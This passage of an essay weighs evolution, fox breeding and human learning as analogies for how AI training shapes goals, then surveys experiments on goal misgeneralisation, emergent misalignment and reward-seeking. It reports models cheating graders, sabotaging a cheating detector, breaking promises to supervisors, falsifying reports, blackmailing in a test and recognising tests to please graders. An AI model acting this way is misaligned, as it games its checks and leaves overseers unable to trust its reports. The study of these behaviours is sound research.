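The foxes are weaker evidence than they once seemed that selecting for one trait alters others. *Facial shape differences between rats selected for tame and aggressive behaviors* calls such changes "off-target", but Lord and colleagues found that white patches and floppy ears had already appeared on the Canadian farms. White patches occur in 12 percent of the selected foxes and only 1 percent of the unselected ones, but both populations are small enough for chance to explain the difference, and nobody has shown that the foxes with patches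 are tamer. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply, accepts some of these points about the foxes' origins but calls the tests that Lord and colleagues applied too restrictive. The tiger argument can hold either way, because a trait that nobody monitors can drift without any link to the trait under selection.

The critic still disagreed, arguing that neural networks tend to learn simple functions, so it is misleading to suggest that anything consistent with the tests is about equally likely. The critic added that developers can specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want, which gives them far more control than a breeder, who could not breed a dog to speak perfect English. The danger the critic saw was that developers would choose the wrong examples. The staff member agreed that the preference for simplicity is real but thought it too weak to solve the problem,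 and said that nobody yet knows how to choose the right examples. By this stage they were arguing about neural networks, and more facts about animals wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

Breeding experiments also don't show what happens when an animal's options expand enormously. A caged fox that loves people has few ways to act on that love. The defender who praised dogs for their low stress hormones was less sure about a superintelligent dog, which might fill the world with ideal owners who play with it more than we do, and get rid of us in the process. It would love owners as before but have more power to act on that love, much as people's taste for sugar eventually led them to sucralose. No breeding programme has tested for this. Christiano's hope that breeders could adjust the animals as they became more capable is reasonable, but it concerns what the breeders could do, and the foxes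 provide no evidence about that.

### A lifetime as a training run

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes instead compared the human genome to the code that programmers write, learning during a lifetime to the training run, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the trained model. Evolution then corresponds to the search for a good learning algorithm, which engineers mostly do themselves.

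He was arguing against the idea that gradient descent will do what evolution did and design a general intelligence from scratch, without its makers understanding how it works. People who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics rather than running an automated search through thousands of generations of flying machines. People also invented every well-known learning algorithm. Searching for one automatically takes a lot of computation, because testing a single candidate can keep a supercomputer busy for weeks.

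Large language models fit this mapping only in part. People wrote the learning algorithm, but gradient descent determined most of what happens inside the finished model, which can learn a new task from a few examples without changing its parameters. Byrnes noticed something like this in GPT-3 but doubted that it was the right kind of learning for general intelligence. If the models of 2026 are generally intelligent, gradient descent has done part of what evolution did for humans, as well as part of what humans do by learning within a lifetime.

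Byrnes expected serious problems with goals on either picture and had no idea which would be safer. He also expected engineers to copy how the brain learns but not its reward system, since an AI doesn't need to regulate a heartbeat or fear spiders. They would probably start with whatever reward was easy to write down and then proceed by trial and error.

In 2022, Pope made a similar comparison for the goal inference. Learning changes a brain directly, as gradient descent changes a network, while evolution can only adjust a much smaller genome. Humans evolved once, but there are billions of people, with somewhat different brains and very different upbringings. Researchers can also observe living people and even intervene, whereas much about our ancestors' circumstances is guesswork. For these reasons Pope gave human learning far more weight than evolution, though he later shifted towards results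 from machine learning.

Pope found a fairly simple relation between what individual people had found rewarding and what they valued. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and wouldn't abolish them after becoming very powerful. People's goals still differ from reward itself. Most people wouldn't press a button that stimulated their brain's reward system as strongly as possible but killed someone in their family, because they care about their families and not about reward as such. Pope concluded that people keep the values that earlier rewards helped to form, which is much less alarming than a mind with values unrelated to its training.

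A reader asked how this could explain the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that humanity might waste opportunities over astronomical stretches of time. It's hard to see what childhood reward would teach that. Another reader answered that people get such aims from ideas that took thousands of years to develop, and that an AI could get them by imitating human thought. This seems right, but it means that much of what people value comes from a shared culture, which affects how many separate cases they provide.

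### Screening off

Pope also argued that a person's learning process "screens off" evolution, meaning that once we know how the person learns, knowing how humans evolved gives us no further help in predicting that person's values.

Suppose a factory has two machines that each make both fair and loaded dice. A loaded die shows a six half the time, and a fair one shows it a sixth of the time. Nine in ten dice from machine A are loaded, but only one in ten from machine B. If you know only which machine made a die, the chance of a six is about 47 percent for machine A and 20 percent for machine B. But if you examine the die and find that it's loaded, the chance is 50 percent whichever machine made it, so the state of the die screens off the machine.

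In Pope's argument, evolution is the machine, a person's brain and surroundings are the die, and that person's values are the roll. The logic is sound, but it applies fully only to someone who has examined the die, which here would mean describing the human reward system and learning process in enough detail. Nobody can do that yet, so the history of selection may still help to explain why people like sugar.

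Evolution is still relevant to predicting what kind of system a new design process will produce, a question that screening off doesn't address. AI developers try to turn their intentions into a reward, which then shapes a system. A participant in a later discussion described two gaps in the human case, one between what people value and what maximises their rewards, and another between what they value and what would spread their genes. An AI could likewise have a gap between its values and its reward, and another between its values and its designers' intentions. Another participant expected the second gap to be much smaller in AI, because developers can specify what they want in far more detail than evolution did. Human learning is mainly evidence about the first gap, between values and reward.

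### Billions of people, one kind of reward system

People share nearly all their genes and much of their culture, so human learning provides an effective sample far smaller than the number of people, as with evolved minds. A farmer who plants one variety of wheat in a million fields will learn a lot about soil but almost nothing about other varieties. Billions of childhoods can likewise show how different experiences affect what people value, given a human reward system. But they can't show what a mind with a very different reward system would come to value, which is the question AI raises if Byrnes is right about what engineers will build.

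Pope more or less conceded this when a reader asked about a snake with human-level intelligence that grows up in human society. He answered that the snake would probably learn to value very different things from a human with the same experiences, because it lacks our reward circuitry. He also explained that he gave evolution so little weight as a source of evidence about how values form, not as a cause of human values. The reader still thought the answer about the snake was hard to reconcile with that low weight. Pope's distinction is fair, but the snake example shows that the human evidence leaves out the effect of having different reward circuitry.

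The fox farm has run a small version of the missing experiment. Besides the tame line, the team bred a line for aggression towards people. Trut operated on pregnant vixens to move embryos between tame and aggressive mothers, so that a single litter contained pups of both kinds, which the team could tell apart by coat colour. Trut recalls an aggressive vixen whose tame foster pups ran to the cage door wagging their tails whenever someone came by. She growled, picked them up by the neck and threw them back into the nest. Her own pups growled at the visitor and went back by themselves. The team saw repeatedly that pups took after their genetic mothers. The pups were very young, and the differences they inherited may have gone beyond the reward system. Still, the result suggests that the same upbringing can produce very different attitudes in genetically different brains.

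### Success at what?

Another objection to using human learning is that nobody can say what would count as success. We can state evolution's criterion without looking at the outcome, so we can observe that people don't pursue it. The first reader to comment on Pope's argument asked what the criterion for learning was supposed to be. If it is simply to acquire human values, people succeed by definition, and we learn nothing from their success.

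There are several possible criteria, and the answer depends on which one is used. If the criterion is reward in the brain, the button example shows a mismatch, since people give up reward for other things. If it is what parents and teachers intend, the record is mixed. Many children turn out roughly as their parents hoped, but values shift noticeably between generations, and plenty of children learn to follow the rules only while someone is watching. A third suggestion was that learning aims at whatever used to help our ancestors reproduce, such as cooperation, sex and sweet food. People do very well by that standard, but another reader objected that it only lowers the standard until it is easy to meet. Evolution may have produced these stand-ins because fitness itself was too hard to instil, and it had millions of attempts to find ones that worked.

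For AI, reward is probably the most useful of these, because developers write down a reward and can check whether a system pursues it. On that reading, human learning suggests that a learner can come to value things through reward, keep valuing them when its circumstances change, and still not care about reward itself. Whether developers would welcome that result depends on what the learner comes to value. Parents have little control over this, because they can't change what a child's brain finds rewarding, and some of what it finds rewarding is cruel or dishonest. Breeders can choose what to select for, but they can't adjust a brain directly. Developers can choose what to select for and also adjust the system directly, and no animal or human case shows what happens when someone does both.

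## What do AI training experiments add?

AI researchers can change the feedback or the environment and train a system again, which nobody can do with human evolution. These experiments could show that training produces unpredictable goals, that it produces the behaviour it rewards and little else, or that it produces pursuit of the reward itself. Human evolution did not produce pursuit of the reward, since hardly anyone pursues reproductive fitness. How much the experiments can be used to understand evolution, or evolution to understand the experiments, depends partly on how similar the two processes are.

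### Two equations

Biologists use an equation published by Russell Lande in the 1970s to predict how selection changes traits that depend on many genes, such as height. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* describes it as the key theoretical tool for studying how such traits evolve. The version for several traits, as *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* writes it, is

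Δ*z̄* = **G***β*.

Δ*z̄* lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. *β*, the selection gradient, lists how steeply the logarithm of average fitness rises with each trait's average. **G** is a table of genetic variances, which measure each trait's heritable variation, and covariances, which measure how far the genes that raise one trait also raise another. The equation is an approximation, and *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* stresses that the standard form relies on genetic values following a bell curve.

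The gradient-descent update, turned round so that it raises a reward instead of lowering an error, is

Δ*θ* = *η*∇*R*.

Here *θ* is the list of parameters, ∇*R* lists how steeply the reward rises with each one, and *η* is the step size. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a single number, while Lande's equation multiplies it by a table of genetic variances and covariances, so selection on one trait can also change another. Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of 0.4, and their covariance is 0.3. The selection gradient is 0.5 for the first trait and zero for the second, which doesn't itself affect fitness. In one generation the first trait rises by 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20, and the second by 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15.

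Much the same happens in a network if we look at its behaviours instead of its parameters. Let *J* be a table of how strongly each parameter affects each behaviour, and let *b* list how steeply the reward rises with each behaviour. If the reward depends on the parameters only through those behaviours, a gradient step of small size *η* changes the behaviours by *ηJJ*ᵀ*b*. Here *JJ*ᵀ plays the role of **G**. It links two behaviours when they depend on the same parameters, so rewarding a chatbot for politeness could also make it more willing to agree with false statements. But *JJ*ᵀ describes the structure of a single network, whereas **G** describes the differences among living individuals that selection needs in order to act.

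### When selection follows the gradient

Under some simplifying assumptions, natural selection is a noisy form of gradient ascent. Suppose an organism's genome is a list of continuous numbers. The organism splits into two offspring, each with a tiny random mutation, and the fitter one is more likely to become the next parent. Mutations are equally likely in every direction, so on average, changes at right angles to the fitness gradient cancel out and the genome moves in the direction in which fitness rises fastest.

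This requires a fixed measure of fitness, a fixed-length genome of continuous numbers, and tiny, unbiased mutations. It also requires either a population of one or two that never exchanges genes, or a larger population whose genes mix so thoroughly that each mutation spreads or disappears according to its own effect on fitness.

Real evolution violates all of these conditions to some degree. DNA is a string of discrete letters. Fitness depends on what other organisms are doing, so evolution often resembles a program that trains by playing against itself more than ordinary training. Populations split into species. Some genes spread at the organism's expense, such as a cluster in mice called the *t* haplotype, which poisons sperm that don't carry it. The model also leaves out learning and culture, so it relates gradient descent to the evolution of genomes, not to brain development.

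Even where the conditions hold, "equivalent" is a strong word for this result. The gradient is the only direction that stands out in the setup, so nearly any method that tries small changes and favours the better ones will follow it on average. Gradient descent usually estimates the slope from a random batch of examples, so the noise in two parameters that matter for the same examples may always move together, whereas the model mutates each parameter independently. Gradient descent is also faster. With a million parameters, only about a thousandth of a typical mutation's length lies along the gradient, so a gradient step of the same length gains about a thousand times as much.

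Neither equation has a term for motives, which probably matters more for the goal inference. In both, a motive can spread only because it affects the score or because it accompanies something else that does.

### Selection among answers

Reinforcement learning is the part of AI training that most resembles selection. A model produces several answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training can only reward behaviours that appear, just as selection can only act on traits that appear. Biologists use an equation called the replicator dynamics to describe how types that do better than average spread, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that standard learning rules reduce to the same equation as their steps become very small. The biologist Steven Frank's *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic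 learning* (2025) goes further and puts learning algorithms and natural selection in one mathematical framework.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, used the Price equation to track how traits spread in language models. They treat a model's possible answers as the population, and an answer "reproduces" to the extent that a training step makes it more probable.

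In one experiment, researchers gave a small model multiple-choice sums with four options, along with a suggestion from "another person". The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestions were right during training, from 10 to 90 percent, and ran a comparison without suggestions. After 100 updates, they tested each model on 512 sums with wrong suggestions. Models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. When the training suggestions had been right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or there had been none, the wrong suggestions had almost no effect. On average, the equation's total came within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means always following the suggestion.

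Following a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time is no better than guessing among four options, so it makes sense that training favoured following only the more accurate ones. But if half the suggestions are right, a model that follows them scores just 50 percent, while one that does the sums could score 100. Training produced an easy habit that often worked, much as natural selection produced a taste for sugar. The habit wasn't what the researchers had rewarded, but it is easy to explain, since it appeared only where the suggestions were useful.

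Soubki and colleagues call traits that spread this way hitchhikers and compare them to the floppy ears of the Siberian foxes, although that trait predated the experiment. Their equation can explain a change only after it has happened, because it uses the model's probabilities after each step.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tries to forecast how common a behaviour will become during reinforcement learning. It measures how common the behaviour is beforehand and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. The behaviour's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between how often it happens and how often it doesn't) should then grow at a rate proportional to that advantage. By this rule, a rare misbehaviour isn't much safer than a common one. A behaviour that starts in 1 percent of answers has to gain 4.6 units of log-odds to reach half of them, and one that starts in 0.01 percent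 has to gain 9.2, so with the same advantage, a behaviour that is a hundred times rarer takes only twice as long.

A related equation, with one constant fitted to a single run, predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The behaviour equation also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. These results count against the view that training effects are unpredictable, at least for behaviours that someone has thought to measure.

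### The coin that moved

In the best-known early experiment on AI goals, reported in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end. They still dodged obstacles skilfully, so the change had disrupted their abilities less than their apparent goal of reaching the coin.

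In another of their games, agents earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so picking up every one made sense. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. For agents this simple, that is a close parallel to humans, who evolved a taste for sugar and also enjoy sucralose, which provides almost no calories.

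The researchers had changed how closely the intended goal matched an easier one, and no one could tell from the agents' training scores which goal they had learned. The result therefore supports the claim that training can instil goals other than the rewarded one. It gives less support to the claim that those goals will be bizarre, because "go right" is an obvious lesson from levels that always end on the right. The remedy was also simple, since the agents missed the coin much less often when the researchers placed it randomly in as few as 2 percent of the training levels.

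Brown and Young (2026) have since studied the same problem on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on one task or several in succession, using more than 100 training sequences, and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features helped drive what the agents did, roughly as the coin experiment would suggest.

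### The same behaviour with a different meaning

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on a narrow task can change its behavior well beyond that task. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. They called this effect emergent misalignment, and it also appeared on a wider set of questions, though at a much lower rate.

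In the most informative comparison, the insecure code stayed the same, but the user asked for it for a class on computer security. The model trained on these exchanges did not become hostile. It had learned the same behaviour, so the hostility in the original experiment must have come from what the behaviour implied there. The model had presumably learned from human writing that a programmer who secretly plants flaws is malicious and one who supplies a teacher with examples is being helpful.

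This experiment is evidence that training can instil traits nobody intended. It also shows that such traits can be intelligible, since the model moved towards a recognisable human villain rather than an alien goal. Natural selection had no comparable set of characters to draw on. The effect came from training on fixed examples, though, so the experiment doesn't show what training by reward would produce on its own.

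Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic took up that question in November 2025. They used coding tasks from the company's real training, choosing ones where a model could cheat, for instance by making a program exit in a way that the grader recorded as a success. They first gave the model documents describing such tricks so that it would discover them sooner. The model learned to cheat, and at around the same point it began to behave badly on tests unrelated to the tasks. In one test, it was supposed to work on a tool for detecting cheating, and it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

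Ordinary safety training on chat-style conversations made the model look well behaved in chats, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Stopping the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable each helped more. With the last change, the model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent.

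In terms of the two equations, that instruction left the rewarded behaviour in place and changed what came with it. Breeders can't do the same with foxes, because they can't explain to a fox what the breeding is for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) caution in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the method is only a partial fix, because models trained with it can still generalise in undesirable ways.

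Both experiments have mixed implications for the goal inference. Training reliably produced the rewarded behaviour, along with broader traits that were hard to foresee. But changing a sentence or two removed most of those traits, so they don't seem to be an inevitable result of selection by score.

### Siding with the grader

A model that does good work to get a high score and one that does it because users want it will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues, at the testing organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, found a way to tell the two apart. They wrote thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts about what different parties prefer, then trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in code and users prefer a longer way. In the other, the preferences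 are reversed. If each copy uses the way its own grader rewards, the model is giving more weight to the grader than to users.

They applied this to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at successive points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They used three harmless choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. Covering every pairing in both directions took 36 retrained copies of each version. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing documents.

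Højmark and colleagues also tested a choice that matters more. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
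|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. A test in which the model could falsify reports gave a similar pattern. The shorter account on OpenAI's blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a simpler case without planted documents. When a late version was asked for a random odd number but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones, it answered 4.

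This experiment varied the amount of reinforcement learning, and the result supports the hypothesis that the model pursues the reward itself, or at least the grader's approval. This is where AI differs most from humans. In TekhneMakre's terms, humans are selection-misaligned with evolution, but a model that seeks its reward is pursuing exactly what its training selected for. It is still values-misaligned, because its developers wanted honesty and used the reward only to get it.

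The difference may arise because our ancestors lacked the relevant concept, while a language model has read about graders and rewards before anyone starts to reward it. The o3 run is therefore fairly close to an experiment that nobody could run on our ancestors, and its result matches what the missing-concept explanation predicts. It isn't a clean test, because training also scores a model far more often than selection scored people and adjusts it far more directly.

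People who relied on the human case alone would have wrongly expected the problem here to be goals unrelated to the reward, and would have taken an AI's interest in the reward as a sign that training had worked. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several closely related motives are about as plausible as caring about reward and carry different risks.

### Why variety might not help

Varied training largely solved the coin problem, since an agent that always ran right began to lose points. But it may not solve reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward will score well however many tasks its developers add. Training would then have no low scores with which to penalise the reward-seeking.

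Variety could even make things worse by favoring reward-seeking, the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Suppose a training run has 1,000 problems. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there gets as much practice as reward-seeking. If they are spread evenly across 100 environments, each local trick gets practice on ten problems, while reward-seeking still gets practice on all 1,000. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided training is diverse enough, and the diversity needed follows a regular law.

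*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general theory called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make each trait more or less common during training, and they checked it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The theory predicts that with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. But honestly trying to do what the user wants might also work across environments. Which of the two spreads should depend on how common each is at the start and on how often graders reward something the user didn't want.

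The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes mainly from one run of one model. At the end of an AI safety course, vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3, an openly documented model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result is hard to interpret, since they had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. The effect may also be absent because Olmo was trained differently.

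Redwood Research had separately trained two other models to cheat on coding tests. In gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour on one style choice was 86 percentage points, up from 33 in the unmodified model. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more thoroughly. Both results fit the idea that rewarding exploits makes a model more inclined to satisfy the grader in general, though the effects differ greatly in size.

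### Repeating a run

AI researchers can also repeat a run from the same starting point, as Lenski did with bacteria. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy project that did this. A small model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, and after each answer it chose its own reward from 0 to 9. Zhong ran this 60 times, in two groups that differed in how the model was asked to choose its reward. Within each group, every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

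All 60 models ended up somewhat different. Some claimed human-like feelings, one kind became party loyalists, and others rewarded themselves for announcing that their answer deserved full marks. This is the clearest case of unpredictable results in any of these experiments, but the training criterion put almost no limits on the answers. Training that rewards correct sums leaves much less room for variation. So the experiment mostly shows that chance determines whatever the criterion leaves open. Testing whether chance also determines motives under ordinary rewards would require repeating ordinary training in a similar way.

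Models inherit other traits from older models. Developers often train a new model on answers written by an older one, and try to delete any answers that show bad behaviour. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, investigated why this works so poorly for Google's Gemini. Two of the traits they studied, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test, came largely from the older model. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed these traits, while deleting the prompts did not. They don't know which features of the data carried the traits across. In these cases the reward had little to do with the outcome, and an explanation based only on selection would have missed the cause.

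### The critics' answer

A critic of the evolution analogy can accept nearly all of these results and still reject the pessimistic conclusion. In each case, researchers found a fault, worked out its cause and largely removed it. They used slightly more varied levels for the agents that ran past the coin, a request that made the behaviour innocent for the hostile coding model, and an instruction for the cheating model. Human evolution included no such diagnosis and repair. This makes Pope's view that people should now learn about AI from AI more plausible, since no study of human ancestors would have led anyone to try the instruction that worked on the cheating model.

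The critic can add that rewarding good conduct can make a model generally better, just as training on a little malicious code can make one generally worse. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, in realistic situations in areas including health, science and education. The improvement, measured against a model trained with the same amount of computation, carried over to more than 50 benchmarks. A defender of the analogy would reply that a model seeking its grader's approval might also improve on those benchmarks, because they have graders too.

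That reply has some merit, but it could be used to dismiss any good result, so it needs its own evidence. The o3 experiment provides some for models without safety training, but it doesn't show how much grader-following would remain in a finished product. MacDiarmid's results suggest that safety training can remove bad behaviour in the situations it covers while leaving it elsewhere, and that wider coverage helps.

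One weakness of all these experiments is that they tested systems much less capable than the ones people worry about most. The coin agents could not have understood what a coin was for, the model that followed wrong suggestions had half a billion parameters, and Højmark and colleagues mostly used short programming tasks. Greater capability could help if it let a system grasp what its developers meant, but it could do harm if it let the system work out what graders will check. The results so far don't establish either possibility.

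The other weakness is that behaviour is only an indirect sign of goals. The late version of o3 might value approval for its own sake, seek it to protect some other aim, or just have a strong habit of checking what counts as success. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover the first two. Looking inside a model should eventually help to tell these apart. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, whose internal activity increasingly distinguished tasks that were easier to exploit from others as training went on. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This shows that the model was using the representation, but not for what purpose.

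Tests of behaviour may also get harder to trust. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models recognised that they were being tested. One reasoned that it should side with users because that was what graders would reward. To avoid this, the researchers used training to plant beliefs about what the grader preferred. They are unsure whether this method will work on more capable models, which might notice that someone had altered their beliefs.

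## Is human evolution still the only case that counts?

Training experiments give researchers far more cases to learn from than evolution does, but Yudkowsky's rule for choosing evidence would exclude nearly all of them. He states the rule in item 15 of *AGI Ruin*. The item predicts that an AI's abilities will grow quickly and that many of the conditions keeping it safe will fail at about the same time, as he thinks happened with humans. He imagines readers who reject this comparison because, for example, gradient descent can pass more information to the mind it shapes than natural selection could. Such readers, he writes, rely on cases in which no optimizer produced a general intelligence, and neglect "our one data point actually featuring the phenomenon in question".

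Yudkowsky also accuses these readers of confusing two ways of forecasting. Taking the outside view means predicting from similar past cases, while taking the inside view means reasoning about how the thing itself works. He thinks the readers choose their cases using a theory about which details matter, which is the inside view, and then call the result the outside view. He may be right, but he relies on such a theory too. Human evolution is the only member of the class "optimizers that produced a general intelligence", and anyone who prefers that class to another needs a theory about which details matter.

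The known cases resemble a future superhuman AI in different ways:

| Case | Is the result generally intelligent? | Does the process adjust the mind directly? | Was anyone trying to instil a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Yes | No | No |
| Fox breeding | No | No | Yes |
| One person's upbringing | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Agents in the coin game | No | Yes | Yes |
| Today's leading AI models | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
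| Future superhuman AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky's rule uses only the question about general intelligence. He has good reason to focus on it, because only a general intelligence can invent contraception or sucralose and so find new ways to get what it wants. But he also has to assume that the other differences matter little. On that assumption, a process that adjusts a mind directly, with people checking the results, will go wrong in much the same way as a process with neither feature.

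The rule may also include more cases than Yudkowsky wants. A newborn can't do chemistry but an adult can, so a person's upbringing arguably produces a general intelligence too. He could answer that evolution had already built the learner and childhood only develops it. But engineers also build a learner before gradient descent starts, so that answer would partly disqualify AI training too.

In 2022, by contrast, Pope thought that about 60 percent of our expectations about an AI's values should come from how people learn their values, about 4 percent from evolution, and 36 percent from everything else, including economics, politics, game theory, the ecology of microbes, and machine learning results. He said he hadn't considered these figures very deeply. He later added that learning more about the theory of neural networks had led him to give machine learning results quite a lot more weight,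 but he gave no new figures.

These weights can matter more than any particular piece of evidence. Suppose evolution alone would suggest a 95 percent chance of a dangerous goal mismatch, and all other evidence together would suggest 30 percent. The weighted average is about 33 percent with Pope's 4 percent weight on evolution, and about 89 percent with a 90 percent weight, which is closer to Yudkowsky's position. At a 4 percent weight, no discovery about human evolution could move the average by more than four percentage points. This is one reason to be wary of fixed weights, since a surprising result should be able to count for more than evidence from its source usually does.

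Pope has to assume that how close a process is to the mind it shapes matters a great deal, and that human learning, with a reward system that evolution refined over millions of years, resembles training on a reward that engineers wrote. He accepted that humans are a tiny sample of all possible minds, which greatly limits what anyone can conclude from them, but he answered that evolution is an even smaller sample. That's a good reason to prefer human learning to evolution as evidence, but not to rely heavily on either.

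### Has direct evidence replaced the analogy?

Evolution may once have been the best evidence about AI, but it may now be out of date. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes this point by comparing two arguments about war. Because most wars have caused fewer than a million casualties, it is reasonable to start by forecasting that the next one probably will too. But it would be absurd to conclude from the same record that the war between Russia and Ukraine has caused fewer than a million, because people have estimated its casualties, and even a poor estimate is worth far more than the average of other wars. According to the post, a comparison with evolution could reasonably have been part of a best guess about AI in 2005. Now researchers can see how trained systems behave in situations unlike their training.

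The author also recalls expecting in 2015 that any AI capable of intelligent behaviour would have obvious goals, because intelligent animals do. But language models then learned to hold intelligent conversations with little sign of having goals. The example is somewhat weaker now that models work towards an assigned goal for hours at a time, but it still shows how an analogy with animals can mislead.

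The comparison with war works well for questions about present systems, but the goal inference is mostly about systems that don't exist yet. If a war has killed 50,000 people in six months, nobody needs the history of warfare to estimate the deaths so far. History does help in estimating the final total, because it shows how often wars escalate after a slow start. Evidence about today's AI models is like the six-month count. It should probably dominate forecasts about next year's models, but forecasts about far more capable models should give other evidence more weight than that.

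One commenter under the post thought "the evolution argument" was an unfair name. In the commenter's view, the underlying argument is that we can't tell from a low training error how a system achieves it, so we can't tell how the system will behave elsewhere. The commenter saw evolution as one piece of evidence for this argument, which would hold without it, and agreed that people should now study how AI works and drop the analogies.

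Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the AI company Mechanize, go further. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue that the direct evidence contradicts Yudkowsky and Soares. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that were not in its training data, often giving it new tools, but they rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed six kinds of misbehaviour as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are rare and recognisably human.

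Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly behaviour weak evidence, because companies trained the models until they behaved that way, and many goals could make a system act friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or planning to poison everyone, but nobody should take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

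The coworker example is less helpful than it looks, because we trust the coworker mainly from knowing that people very rarely poison their colleagues, and we have no similar record for superhuman AI. But Yudkowsky and Soares also go too far when they argue that most of the goals that could produce friendly behaviour would end badly. Training doesn't pick goals at random, so we can't infer how likely bad goals are from how many of them are possible.

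In December 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, made the related complaint that some people became much more worried when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved strangely in 2023, but didn't become less worried when later chatbots behaved well. These reactions are inconsistent. Suppose one theory gives an 80 percent chance of bizarre behaviour in a new model, and a rival theory gives 40 percent. Seeing the behaviour favours the first theory by 2 to 1, so not seeing it favours the rival, by 60 to 20, or 3 to 1.

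### Evidence from before the danger

The main reply is that all the direct evidence comes from systems that aren't yet capable enough to be very dangerous. In point-by-point comments on the Mechanize essay, a reader who signs as S.K. observed that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world. A model would gain nothing by trying to destroy humanity, so its restraint is little evidence about its goals. S.K. also doubted that models' misbehaviour is always humanlike, since several models have developed an odd preoccupation with spirals that nobody has explained.

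A commenter on another copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. In the commenter's view, if a person can think of a way to deceive an AI's trainers that current models can't, that is already a reason to worry about future models. The commenter thought it silly to answer a logical argument about future systems by saying there is no empirical evidence.

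Yudkowsky had given reasons to expect this gap in items 10 to 14 of the essay on MIRI's website. Developers can't train an AI by letting it do lethal things and marking them as wrong, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope the results carry over. Some problems may also appear only at high levels of ability. In his example, an AI deliberately behaves better than it otherwise would to deceive its programmers. He reasoned that if this problem is about average in how early it appears, about half of all the problems will appear later.

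A model has already shown a mild form of that problem, when it recognised a test by Højmark and colleagues and sided with users to please its graders. Yudkowsky had expected this kind of deception from superintelligent systems, so present models seem to be more informative than he thought. By his own estimate, though, about half the problems would not yet be visible.

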